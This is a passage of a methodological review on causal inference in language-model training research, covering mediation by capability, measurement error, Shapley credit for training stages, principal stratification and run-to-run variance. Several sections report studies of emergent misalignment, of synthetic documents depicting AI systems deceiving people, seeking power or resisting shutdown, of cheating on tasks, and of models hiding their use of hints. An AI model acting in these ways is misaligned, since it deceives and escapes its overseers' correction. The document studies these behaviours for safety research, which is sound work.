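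Misaligned models had become poor at recognizing their own writing, so Tagade and colleagues also tried damaging this skill. They trained models on the task with random labels, which should reduce performance to guessing. In both open models they tested, adding this training before or after the original harmful training produced more misalignment than the harmful training alone. This is closer to an experiment on the mediator. However, training on random labels could do harm whatever the task, so the comparison needs a control with random labels on a task unrelated to the model's identity.

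### Removing a persona

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried instead to remove the disposition and leave the abilities alone. He gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in the model's internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Before doing any harmful fine-tuning, he extracted a small set of directions, the persona subspace, from many such differences in four subject areas.

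He then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while removing those directions from its internal activity at every step. Broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to 0.0%. Removing a random set of directions of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without any harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This result does not cleanly separate disposition from ability, because the model also stopped learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the bad advice it had trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although Nadaf had required in advance that it stay within five points. The drop is partly due to the measure. He scored the narrow task and the broad misalignment on the same scale, so anything that made every answer look well aligned would lower both scores. He also did not test the model's general abilities after the removal.

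A second intervention had a side effect that is easier to interpret. Nadaf kept the model's directions in place but prevented fine-tuning from changing a related set of directions in its weights. Broad misalignment, measured by how much the model preferred misaligned answers, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 with a random set of directions. The model also became much worse at portraying a competent bad character on request, and its score fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 with the random set.

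Nadaf says he cannot tell whether he removed a misaligned disposition or the capacity to represent a character at all. The problem goes beyond this study. Playing a reckless adviser on request is a capability by the usual definition, because the model can do it when it tries, while doing so without being asked is the misalignment. If both depend on the same internal structure, nobody can change the misalignment while holding the capability fixed, and a direct effect "at constant capability" doesn't correspond to any model that could exist. The mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following benchmarks that most studies adjust for don't measure this capability, so their estimates of the direct effect would include any effect that runs through it.

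### How measurement error moves the direct effect

Even where an ability is separate enough to hold fixed, researchers see only a noisy score for it. The resulting bias has a known form when the relationships are linear. With T, C and Y as in the causal graph, suppose that

C = aT + u

Y = dT + bC + e.

The direct effect is d and the indirect effect is ab. Suppose the analyst observes C plus random error that has nothing to do with the training. Let λ be the reliability of the score, the share of its variance among equally trained models that comes from real differences. A regression then gives

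estimated direct effect = d + (1 − λ)ab

estimated indirect effect = λab.

The estimated total effect is still correct, but part of the indirect effect is counted as direct. Suppose training adds 10 points of capability, each point lowers shortcut-taking by 0.8 points, and the direct effect of the training is +3. The indirect effect is then −8 and the total is −5. If the capability measure has a reliability of 0.5, the analyst would estimate an indirect effect of −4 and a direct effect of −1. The analyst would wrongly conclude that, with capability held fixed, the training made the model less inclined to take shortcuts, when it made the model more inclined to take them.

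A benchmark that ranks released models well can still have a reliability of only 0.5 among similar models, because reliability depends on how widely the models differ. Suppose that capability has a standard deviation of 15 points among released models but only 2 among copies trained from one base model, and that the score has an error of 2 points, about the sampling error of a 600-question test at 60% accuracy. The score's reliability is then 0.98 among the released models (225/229) and 0.5 among the copies (4/8). Starting every run from the same base model removes confounding by the base, but it also leaves little real variation in capability to measure.

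If the analyst knows the reliability λ, for instance from giving each model two equivalent tests, they can correct the estimated indirect effect by dividing it by λ. This gives −4/0.5 = −8, so the direct effect is −5 − (−8) = +3.

That kind of repair doesn't work when the training itself inflates the score. If 5 of the measured points come from practice with the benchmark's format, the estimated direct effect in this example would be +7 even with a perfectly reliable score, because the regression treats those 5 points as ability that should have reduced shortcuts by 4 points. Random noise lowered the estimate and test practice raises it, so an analyst who doesn't know the size of each error can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

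### Changing ability one task at a time

An experiment could avoid most of these problems by changing what the model can do on particular tasks, without further training. Suppose a developer writes coding tasks that use an invented software library. A model can do them with the library's documentation but not without it. The developer gives both checkpoints the same tasks and randomly chooses which ones include the documentation. The rates below come from the earlier invented example.

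| | Without documentation | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 4% |
| After training, if it acted only through capability | 40% | 4% |
| After training, if it also changed the disposition | 50% | 6% |

This provides the missing measurement of how often the trained model takes shortcuts on tasks it could do if the experiment did not withhold the documentation. The developer should first confirm that, with the shortcuts removed, both checkpoints succeed with the documentation and fail without it. A third group of tasks could come with documentation for a different library, to check whether extra reading changes the model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to ability.

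The same design would test whether monitorability is independent of capability. A researcher could take the saved checkpoints from one RLVR run and, for a random half of the questions, supply the facts needed to solve them. If capability has no effect, the reasoning should be equally easy to monitor with and without the facts. If opposing effects cancel during training, supplying the facts should raise monitorability at every checkpoint, even though the correlation between capability and monitorability across checkpoints is close to zero.

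Knowledge is easy to supply in a prompt, but skill at long chains of reasoning isn't, so this would settle the question only for tasks where missing knowledge limits the model. For emergent misalignment, a useful first step would be to ask Nadaf's first model, the one that no longer gives misaligned answers, to play a reckless adviser. If it still could, the disposition would be separable from the ability to play that role after all.

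## Do the contributions of successive stages add up?

Mediation analysis divides the effect of one training change between the routes through which it acts. Developers may also want to divide a model's whole change in behaviour between the stages that produced it. Anyone who says that "reinforcement learning caused 60% of the increase" assumes that each stage has a share and that the shares sum to the whole. If one stage alters the effect of another, there are several ways to calculate the shares, with different results.

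### One change divided four ways

In an invented example, a developer trains copies of one base model with and without each of two stages and measures how often each copy cheats.

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 5% | 10% |
| With fine-tuning | 15% | 40% |

Together, the two stages raise the rate by 35 percentage points, from 5% to 40%. Removing fine-tuning from the full recipe would lower the rate to 10%, a drop of 30 points, and removing reinforcement learning would lower it to 15%, a drop of 25 points. These contributions sum to 55 points, more than the total increase. Adding each stage alone to the base model gives only 10 points for fine-tuning and 5 for reinforcement learning, which leaves 20 of the 35 points unexplained.

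Those 20 points are the interaction, the joint effect minus the two separate effects:

40 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 20.

A positive interaction means the stages reinforce each other, and a negative one means they overlap or counteract each other. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) uses the same calculation to study how information from earlier and later phases of a robot's task combines, averaging the interaction over different combinations of the other inputs.

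| What the developer wants to know | Fine-tuning | RL | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much would the rate fall without the stage? | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| How much would the stage raise the base model's rate by itself? | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| How much did the rate rise during the stage? | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| How much credit does the stage get if the interaction is split equally? | 20 | 15 | 35 |

Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for 14%, 43% or 71% of the 35 points, depending on the row. A developer who wants to reduce cheating by dropping a stage needs the figure in the first row. Zhang and colleagues also estimate the effect of skipping a stage, so their scores for different stages need not sum to the total change.

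The third row contains the stage differences, which anyone can calculate from saved checkpoints. They always sum to the total because each stage starts where the previous one stopped, but the later stage's difference includes the whole interaction. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same problem in forecasting. An analyst can explain the whole gap between two forecasts by replacing the old inputs with new ones one at a time, but the order of replacement can change the amount attributed to each input.

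Whether the stages interact at all also depends on the scale. If the full recipe gave 30% instead of 40%, fine-tuning would triple the rate with or without reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning would double it with or without fine-tuning. There would then be no interaction on a multiplicative scale, but there would still be an interaction of 10 percentage points on an additive one. With the original 40%, the stages interact on both scales.

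### What Shapley shares assume

The last row of the table contains Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. Let v(S) be the rate of the behaviour when the developer runs only the stages in the set S, and let n be the number of stages. The Shapley value of stage i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out stage i, and |S| is the number of stages in S. The formula averages what stage i adds over every order in which the developer could put the stages into the recipe. With two stages there are two such orders, so fine-tuning gets (10 + 30)/2 = 20 and reinforcement learning gets (5 + 25)/2 = 15.

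These orders are only a way of calculating each stage's contribution. When the calculation adds fine-tuning to a recipe that already contains reinforcement learning, the developer still runs fine-tuning first. Shapley values therefore don't show what would happen if the developer ran the stages in reverse. Finding that out would require separate experiments.

*Compositional RL* (2026), which uses Shapley values to divide credit among cooperating models, lists the four conditions that only Shapley values satisfy. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable members must get equal shares, a member that never changes the outcome must get nothing, and the shares must add when two games are combined. These conditions are reasonable for dividing a reward. They also split each interaction equally among the members involved, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains. For training stages, this equal split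 is a decision, and no measurement shows that 10 of the 20 points belong to fine-tuning.

The shares also don't show whether the stages interact. Suppose the rates were 5% with neither stage, 25% with fine-tuning only, 20% with reinforcement learning only and 40% with both. The Shapley values would again be 20 and 15, but there would be no interaction, and dropping reinforcement learning would lower the rate by 15 points. In the original example, it would lower the rate by 25 points. A developer who saw only the shares couldn't tell how much dropping the stage would lower the rate.

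Another difficulty is deciding what counts as one stage. Suppose that fine-tuning in the original example has two halves, and that neither has any effect without the other. If the developer lists them as two stages, each half gets 11.7 points, and so does reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning as a whole then gets 23.3 points instead of 20, although the training is the same. This is a serious weakness because real stage boundaries are often a matter of convention.

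Shapley values also take a lot of compute. A full calculation for Olmo 3's three post-training stages needs eight models, one for each combination of stages. The ordinary recipe produces four of them, including the base model, and the developer would have to train the other four.

I would report the four rates themselves where possible, since every row of the table follows from them.

### Interactions in real training

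*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports a small experiment in which models learned to write out modular arithmetic step by step. The experiment covered every combination of eight groups of training data and tested the models every two epochs. Each group contained a random half of the problems with a given number of operators, from two to five. At one point in training, about 66% of the variance between combinations came from interactions, which no sum of separate contributions could reproduce. By the final checkpoint the figure was about 22%. Some pairs of groups also switched between helping and hindering each other, so even the sign of an interaction can depend on when researchers measure it.

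These groups of data all belonged to one kind of training. There is also evidence that stages interact, though most of it concerns ability. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied how many fairly hard problems a model saw in pretraining, then applied reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning helped most after limited exposure to such problems, when it raised by more than 22 points the share of much harder problems that the model solved at least once in 128 attempts. It added little when pretraining had covered many of the fairly hard problems. Part of that decline may be a ceiling effect, since a model that already solves most problems has less room to improve.

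Midtraining can matter in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the OctoThinker study, in which a reinforcement-learning recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but failed on Llama. The guide attributes this to the reasoning-heavy data in Qwen's midtraining, but the two models differ in many other ways. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes more convincing work by Gandhi and colleagues, who changed the data. Further pretraining on text rich in certain reasoning behaviours let a model that had stopped improving under reinforcement learning improve again. Because the model needed both the further pretraining and the reinforcement learning, it makes little sense to credit a percentage of that improvement to reinforcement learning.

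Pretraining is the extreme case. Gupta and colleagues found that the last stage strengthened attention heads formed during pretraining, so without pretraining there would have been nothing to strengthen.

### The same documents at three points in training

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, provide the best example of stages interacting to change a behaviour other than accuracy. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They also trained some models on synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In one set the AI behaves well, and in the other it deceives people, seeks power or resists shutdown.

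They added the documents at three points. Some models trained on them throughout pretraining and midtraining, as about 1% of the data. Others trained on them only in midtraining. A third group finished midtraining without them, then had a short period of continued pretraining on a billion tokens, half of them synthetic. Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

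Each test question describes a situation and offers an aligned and a misaligned action. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents also covered. The last column is the average score on seven capability benchmarks after post-training.

| Documents | When added | Before post-training | After post-training | Change (points) | Capability |
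|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 44.7% | 34.9% | −9.8 | 0.49 |
| Good behaviour | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | +4.0 | 0.45 |
| Good behaviour | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | +18.2 | 0.47 |
| Good behaviour | Continued pretraining | 0.9% | 15.2% | +14.3 | 0.47 |
| Bad behaviour | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | −23.9 | 0.46 |
| Bad behaviour | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | −22.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad behaviour | Continued pretraining | 73.5% | 45.7% | −27.8 | 0.49 |

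The same post-training lowered misalignment by 28 points in one model and raised it by 18 in another, so its contribution depends on the model it started from. Tice and colleagues suggest that the increases came from a mismatch between the two kinds of data. The synthetic documents deal with AI systems escaping control, while the safety examples in post-training mostly deal with harmful requests from users.

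The most surprising result came from models that saw documents about bad behaviour throughout training. Compared with the model that saw no synthetic documents, their misalignment was 6.1 points higher before post-training but 8.0 points lower afterwards. The Shapley value of the documents is the average of these two effects, about −1 point, which makes the documents look almost irrelevant even though their interaction with post-training is −14.1 points.

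Tice and colleagues suggest an untested explanation for the interaction: early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. The result also held on questions whose scenarios the documents did not cover, where the rate after post-training was 19.0% with the documents and 29.2% without them. It did not hold when models saw the documents only late in training. Each figure comes from one training run, so it would be premature to recommend adding stories about dangerous AI to pretraining.

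Differences in the prompts also account for some of the change during post-training. The questions for the base models began by telling the model that it was an AI, but the prompts for the later figures in the table did not. When a system prompt added that statement, the rate for the post-trained model without synthetic documents rose from 34.9% to 41.0%. The rate for the model exposed to bad behaviour throughout stayed at 26.8%, so the reversal was larger.

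The documents about good behaviour lowered the average capability score by 2 to 4 points. Tice and colleagues call this loss minor, although some individual scores fell further. Adding the documents throughout lowered the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 0.85 to 0.74. Adding them late lowered MMLU from 0.53 to 0.47. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, adding them throughout lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.55. Adding documents about bad behaviour throughout lowered it to 0.54, so the PIQA loss evidently has little to do with whether the AI in the documents behaves well.

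### Timing, dose and recency

Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect the later the models saw them. Timing may not be the reason, because the amount of data also differed. Models that saw the documents throughout received about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, and the others received about 0.5 billion. The two late versions are easier to compare because they used the same synthetic data, but the documents made up half of the continued pretraining and only about 1% of midtraining.

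The later documents were also more recent when the researchers tested the base models. In a run of fixed length, a later passage always has less training after it, so the effect of timing can't be separated from the effect of recency. Effects can fade with further training, as when a passage's measurable effect on Speck and Shepard's small models disappeared by the end of training. The results after post-training are compatible with recency playing a part. Continued pretraining on good behaviour had produced a much lower rate than adding the documents throughout (0.9% against 9.2%), but after several billion more tokens its rate was slightly higher (15.2% against 13.2%).

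A second experiment has a similar problem with dose. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They began with only safe text and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. In one version, a special tag also marked harmful passages.

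Base models were safest under ordinary text generation when they started on the safety data after 20% or 60% of training, but starting immediately worked best with a method that discards continuations when the model predicts the harmful tag. The best time to start therefore depends on how the developer will use the model. Average capability was 37.2% with an immediate start, 36.7% and 35.6% with the later starts, and 36.1% with no safety data, so early safety training did not obviously reduce capability.

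An earlier start also meant more safety data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter in itself because more data did not consistently make models safer. However, a moderate amount of data could work better than a small or large amount, regardless of when it comes. To separate the effects of timing and amount, researchers would have to give every model the same documents in the same concentration and change only the starting point. They could separate timing from recency by also varying how much ordinary training follows, so that some early and some late documents come equally long before the test.

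### Why reinforcement learning seemed to change less

The order of the stages causes a related problem when researchers compare stages within one run. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model through post-training, using eight checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning, one from after preference training, and three from RLVR.

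They started with failures on IFEval, the test of instruction following. For each one they found the first wrong token and a better alternative, for instance a comma where the user had forbidden commas. They measured how strongly the model preferred the wrong token by the difference

Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token),

where ℓ is the score the model gives to a token before converting scores into probabilities. They then traced this difference back through the layers to estimate how much each word of the prompt and the answer so far had contributed. A negative contribution means that a word favoured the better token, as the word "commas" should in this example.

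Δℓ fell steadily over training. The contributions shifted most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of fine-tuning and between steps 8,000 and 10,000. Preference training moved them further in the same direction, and RLVR changed them only modestly.

Tan and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between fine-tuning and RLVR. One is that fine-tuning teaches instruction following more directly than RLVR, which concentrates on reasoning. The other is that fine-tuning came first and had already corrected many of the failures, leaving fewer for RLVR to correct. Both explanations predict a large shift followed by a small one. Because the study used only one order of stages and one kind of test, its results can't show which is right.

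Tan and colleagues followed only cases that the model failed at step 1,000 of fine-tuning. Some of these failures would probably have disappeared at the next checkpoint through ordinary fluctuation, which would make the first shift look larger. The study excludes cases that the model got right at step 1,000 but later got wrong, so it can't show whether RLVR damaged anything. It also doesn't measure the effect of the first 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

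A better design would train two copies of the base model, one in each order, and test both on instruction following and mathematics. The two explanations would then predict different results.

| Order | Test | Larger shift if task match decides | Larger shift if coming first decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | Instructions | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning, then RLVR | Mathematics | RLVR | Fine-tuning |
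| RLVR, then fine-tuning | Instructions | Fine-tuning | RLVR |
| RLVR, then fine-tuning | Mathematics | RLVR | RLVR |

Tan and colleagues' result corresponds to the first row, where the explanations agree. They disagree in the other instruction-following row. The researchers should choose the failures from the shared base model and give the two stages similar amounts of training. Olmo 3's RL-Zero variant shows that RLVR can start directly from a base model, so the reverse order is feasible. An easier first step would be to repeat the analysis on mathematics with the existing checkpoints. A large shift during RLVR would support task match, but a small one would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning also teaches mathematics.

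### The content of training and mere progress

A model may also change during a stage because it has trained for longer, in which case almost any data would have had the same effect. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) looked for such changes in 1,418 checkpoints of models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, each trained on one of two large collections of English text. They also trained three architectures on the same data in the same order, with six random seeds each.

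They compared the probability that each model gave to a word with three simple predictors: the word's overall frequency, its probability given the four words before it, and the similarity of its meaning to that of the words around it. Every model went through the same phases. First its predictions came to follow word frequency. Then frequency mattered less and the preceding words mattered more, and finally the pattern settled. The three predictors explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

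If the later of two early checkpoints pays more attention to context, the data used between them are probably not the reason, because models trained on other data changed in the same way. The timing varied, however. Larger models usually reached each phase earlier in one family but later in another, and models trained on one of the data collections needed fewer steps. Two runs can therefore differ at step 1,000 only because one is further along. Comparing them at the same phase would avoid this, but would also remove part of the effect of an intervention that speeds up learning.

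Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction itself may force models through these phases. Their results support this for general English text, but both collections are of that kind, and they tested two of the three architectures only in small models with short training. The study also covers only pretraining and offers no evidence that cheating or sycophancy develops in fixed phases.

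Progress can also change the effect of the content. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training example moved a model towards its final weights. If θ* is the final set of weights, θ is the current set and Δ is an update, the contribution of the update is

‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ·(θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖².

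If a single weight is now 0.2 and ends at 1, an update of 0.1 contributes 0.8² − 0.7² = 0.15. An update that moves the weight away from 1 contributes a negative amount.

They applied this to 18 training runs from the Pythia family, with 154 checkpoints each, sampling the same number of texts from each of 26 subjects at each point. Early in training, literary texts were relatively prominent among the examples that contributed most. Texts on science and computing became more prominent later. The pattern was broadly the same across model sizes and random seeds, though some changes came earlier in larger models. Because the samples were balanced, a change in the mix of subjects can't explain this shift. The same kind of text moved the model by different amounts depending on how far training had progressed.

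Over a whole run, the exact contributions of the updates sum to the squared distance between the first and last weights, because each update starts where the previous one ended. As with the stage differences, this follows from the arithmetic alone, and the updates still depend on each other. If the developer removed the literary texts, every later update would change, and so would the final weights that define the measure.

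Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not directly establish causal effects. Weights closer to the final ones do not necessarily produce more similar behaviour, and choosing a much earlier checkpoint as the endpoint changed the ranking of examples considerably. Their estimates from saved checkpoints were least accurate early in training, when their correlation with exact values was 0.62, compared with 0.95 late in training. When they instead measured influence on prediction in particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science.

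To separate the effects of content and progress, researchers need models that have trained for equally long on different content. Two of Tice and colleagues' models come close to meeting this requirement. They started from the same checkpoint and had the same amount of continued pretraining, but one was trained on text about AI systems behaving well and the other on text about AI systems behaving badly. Their misalignment rates differed by 72.6 percentage points before post-training and by 30.5 percentage points after it. Progress alone cannot explain either gap, because both models had trained for equally long.

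## Do comparisons use the same tasks and enough training runs?

Two models can be hard to compare even if they were trained for equally long. Their scores may come from different test items, even when both were given the same test. The models may also differ no more than two runs of the same training recipe would. Both problems arise whether researchers adjust for tasks, separate out the effects that act through capability, rerun training stages or compare the internals of checkpoints.

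### Rates calculated on different items

In an invented example, a researcher gives two checkpoints the same 100 questions, with and without a hint that points to a wrong answer. When the hint changes a checkpoint's answer, the researcher checks whether the written reasoning includes a statement that the hint was used.

| Items | Number | A follows hint | A admits it | B follows hint | B admits it |
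|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkpoints follow the hint | 10 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Only A follows it | 30 | 30 | 17 | 0 | |
| Neither follows it | 60 | 0 | | 0 | |
| All | 100 | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 | 3 (30%) |

The later checkpoint, B, is as candid as A on the ten items where both follow the hint, with each admitting three times that it used the hint. B's overall admission rate is lower, at 30% compared with A's 50%, only because B no longer follows the hint on the 30 items where A was most candid.

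This is post-treatment selection, because the training changed which items count towards the rate. In general, comparing cases with the same observed value of something the treatment affects has no valid causal interpretation unless that value is essentially random given the treatment and the measured background variables (Jiang, Yang and Ding, 2022). The same problem can affect whole tests, as when Xiong and colleagues keep only cases in which the hints alter at least 5% of outputs.

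The researcher can avoid the selection by counting over all 100 items. A follows the hint without admitting it on 20, and B on 7. This comparison fairly estimates the total effect on hidden use of hints, and it favours B. It doesn't show whether B became more or less candid, because it combines a change in how often the model follows hints with a change in how often it admits doing so.

### Principal stratification

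The formal remedy comes from Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*. They group units by the values that an intermediate variable would take under both treatments. Here, let S(0) be 1 if checkpoint A follows the hint on an item and 0 if not, and let S(1) be the same for B. Each item belongs to one of four groups, called principal strata, according to the pair (S(0), S(1)). Training can't move an item from one stratum to another, because the stratum already describes what happens with and without the training. A comparison within a stratum is therefore a causal effect. For the items on which both checkpoints follow the hint, it is

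τ(1,1) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S(0) = 1, S(1) = 1],

where Y is 1 if the model admits using the hint. In the example, τ(1,1) is 30% − 30% = 0.

On the 30 items where only A follows the hint, B has nothing to admit, so the effect is undefined. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (Rubin, 2006) discusses the same problem in a medical trial that measures a drug's effect on quality of life when some patients die. Comparing the survivors in each group is misleading if the drug affects who survives. The effect on quality of life is defined only for patients who would survive with or without the drug.

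Doctors can't identify those patients directly, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* describes a common assumption that the treatment never causes a death, so anyone who survives without it would also survive with it. But treated survivors still include both people the treatment saved and people who would have lived anyway.

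Developers are better off here because they can run both checkpoints on every item. But the shared items may be few, as they were when Gupta and colleagues compared caving rates in chat format. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* raises the same concern about medical trials, where an effect in a small stratum may be of little use for decisions. The zero effect in the invented example covers only ten of the 100 items, so a developer who expects users to ask different questions learns little from it.

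Principal stratification assumes that a checkpoint always responds to a given item in the same way, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose A has a 40% chance of following the hint on every item, and B has a 10% chance. One test would again produce about 40 changed answers from A and 10 from B, but only about four items would have changed answers from both (100 × 0.4 × 0.1). A second test would produce a mostly different four. The items are all alike, so the strata would reflect only chance.

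Researchers can run each item several times and use the majority result, but this works poorly for borderline items. If a model follows the hint on an item 60% of the time, the majority of five attempts will follow it only 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 attempts 85% of the time. A better method is to estimate each checkpoint's probability of following the hint and compare items on which those probabilities are similar. Even then, following the hint and admitting it happen in the same response. If a model that mentions the hint early in its reasoning is more likely to follow it, selecting responses that followed the hint also favours responses that mention it. More attempts would measure that association more precisely but would not remove it.

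### What pairing solves

Running both checkpoints on the same tasks at least removes differences in the task mix. Using the same tasks prevented a mistake when Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek for *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. An early result suggested that one model did 17.5 points worse in Greek than in English. When they used identical items, required the same answer language and varied only the language of the reasoning, the difference shrank to 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the original gap came from the English questions being easier.

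In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared nine checkpoints from one model's pretraining. They tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by having each checkpoint continue a partly written record of an agent at work. Each checkpoint attempted every problem eight times, for a total of 4,000 attempts per checkpoint. To compare two checkpoints, they paired attempts by problem and attempt number, and gave both checkpoints the same opening steps.

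The share of attempts that solved the task rose from 10.2% at the end of the second stage to 27.3% at the end of the third. Both measurements used the same tasks, so easier tasks can't explain the rise. But the third stage introduced both records of agents at work and training on longer texts, and comparing results on the same tasks can't separate their effects.

Matching by attempt number adds little, because the third attempt by one checkpoint has no connection to the third attempt by another. Success on a given attempt can depend largely on luck. In the same study, the base version of Qwen3-30B solved 24.2% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but solved no task all eight times. A researcher who selected only the tasks it solved in one round would get a different set from the next round.

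Giving both models the same tasks also doesn't ensure a fair comparison when a measure counts only cases that arise partway through a task. Qin and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-35B made a valid new edit after a failed test 31.8% of the time as a base model and 63.8% after post-training. The post-trained model probably recovers from failure more reliably, but the two percentages cover different failures. It ran tests more often and solved more tasks, so its failed tests may have come from harder problems. The two versions also ran in different agent software, so Qin and colleagues call the comparison descriptive. The share of attempts that ended without a change to the code is easier to interpret because it counts every attempt. It fell from 22.6% to 13.0%, although the difference in software may explain some of this drop too.

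Two checkpoints can be given the same prompts and have different correct answers if the prompts ask about the model's own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, for instance whether an edit to a prompt would change their answer. They found the correct answer by running the model several times on the original prompt and on the edited one. This pairing isolates the effect of the edit, but the correct answers depend on how each model behaves.

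Suppose an earlier checkpoint changes its answer on half of the items and predicts whether it will change with 70% accuracy, while a later one changes its answer on 5% and predicts with 95% accuracy. The later checkpoint could score 95% by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. The earlier checkpoint would then have a skill of 20 points and the later one a skill of 0. The subtraction removes the advantage of having one outcome be much more common, but it doesn't make the items equally hard. The few edits that still change the later checkpoint's answer may be unusually difficult to spot.

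### Test items are not training runs

Suppose a developer trains one model with a new dataset and one without it, then tests each on 1,000 items. The developer has 2,000 answers but only two training runs. Testing on more items would make each model's score more precise, but it would not show how much the score would change if the developer retrained the model with a different random seed, the number that determines chance elements such as the order of the data.

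Let σ be the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe, R the number of runs of each version, m the number of fresh test items per run, and p the rate of the behaviour. The standard error of the difference between the two versions is

SE = √[(2/R) × (σ² + p(1 − p)/m)].

If σ is 3 percentage points, p is 20% and there are 1,000 items, the two terms in the second bracket are 9 and 1.6 squared percentage points, so most of the error comes from differences between runs.

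| Runs of each version | Items per run | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.1 points |

Using ten times as many items barely reduces the standard error, while five training runs with 200 items each give a much smaller standard error than one run with 10,000. A developer who counted only the variation between items would calculate a standard error of 1.8 points, so a difference of 5 points would look like strong evidence, at 2.8 standard errors. With the variation between training runs included, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors.

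Repeated attempts at the same task can also look like more evidence than they are, as a rough calculation from Qin and colleagues' results shows. If a model solves a task with probability q, it solves it at least once in two attempts with probability 2q − q². The difference between these probabilities is q(1 − q), the variance of a single attempt. The base version of Qwen3.5-35B solved 34.2% of tasks per attempt and 42.8% at least once in two attempts, so the average variance within a task is about 0.086. Over 4,000 attempts, this gives a standard error of about 0.5 points. The variation between tasks is larger, and with 500 tasks it contributes a standard error of about 1.7 points to an estimate of how the model would do on new tasks of the same kind.

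When Qin and colleagues compare checkpoints, pairing removes much of the 1.7 points. But they had only one pretraining run, so they can't estimate how much a second run would differ. One of the gains they report within a stage is only 1.1 points. If the checkpoints' attempts vary about as much as Qwen3.5-35B's, the standard error of that gain is nearly 0.7 points, not counting differences between runs.

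Results averaged over several seeds don't always come from several training runs. Zeng and colleagues report averages over five seeds with 95% intervals, but each seed draws a new sample of test examples. The intervals therefore reflect variation from the choice of examples and prompts, not the variation that would come from repeating the reinforcement learning.

### How much the results change when training is repeated

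Kirouane and Petrocheilos learned late that comparisons need repeated training runs. They had already spent several weeks building better Greek datasets and interpreting the differences in accuracy when they trained one version of Qwen3.6-35B three times on the same data, changing only the seed.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | No answer in the requested form | Median reasoning length |
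|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect they had been trying to explain, and they withdrew five conclusions. They still defend one accuracy effect, a 6.9-point difference linked to a second phase of training, which is based on 15 separately trained models. The low score in the second run came with many missing answer lines, so some of the variation in accuracy may come from how consistently the models followed the answer format.

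They estimate that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Those numbers assume a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. Three runs are too few to establish this, and the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. By the same formula, detecting the 6.3-point effect could take as few as three runs of each version or as many as 400.

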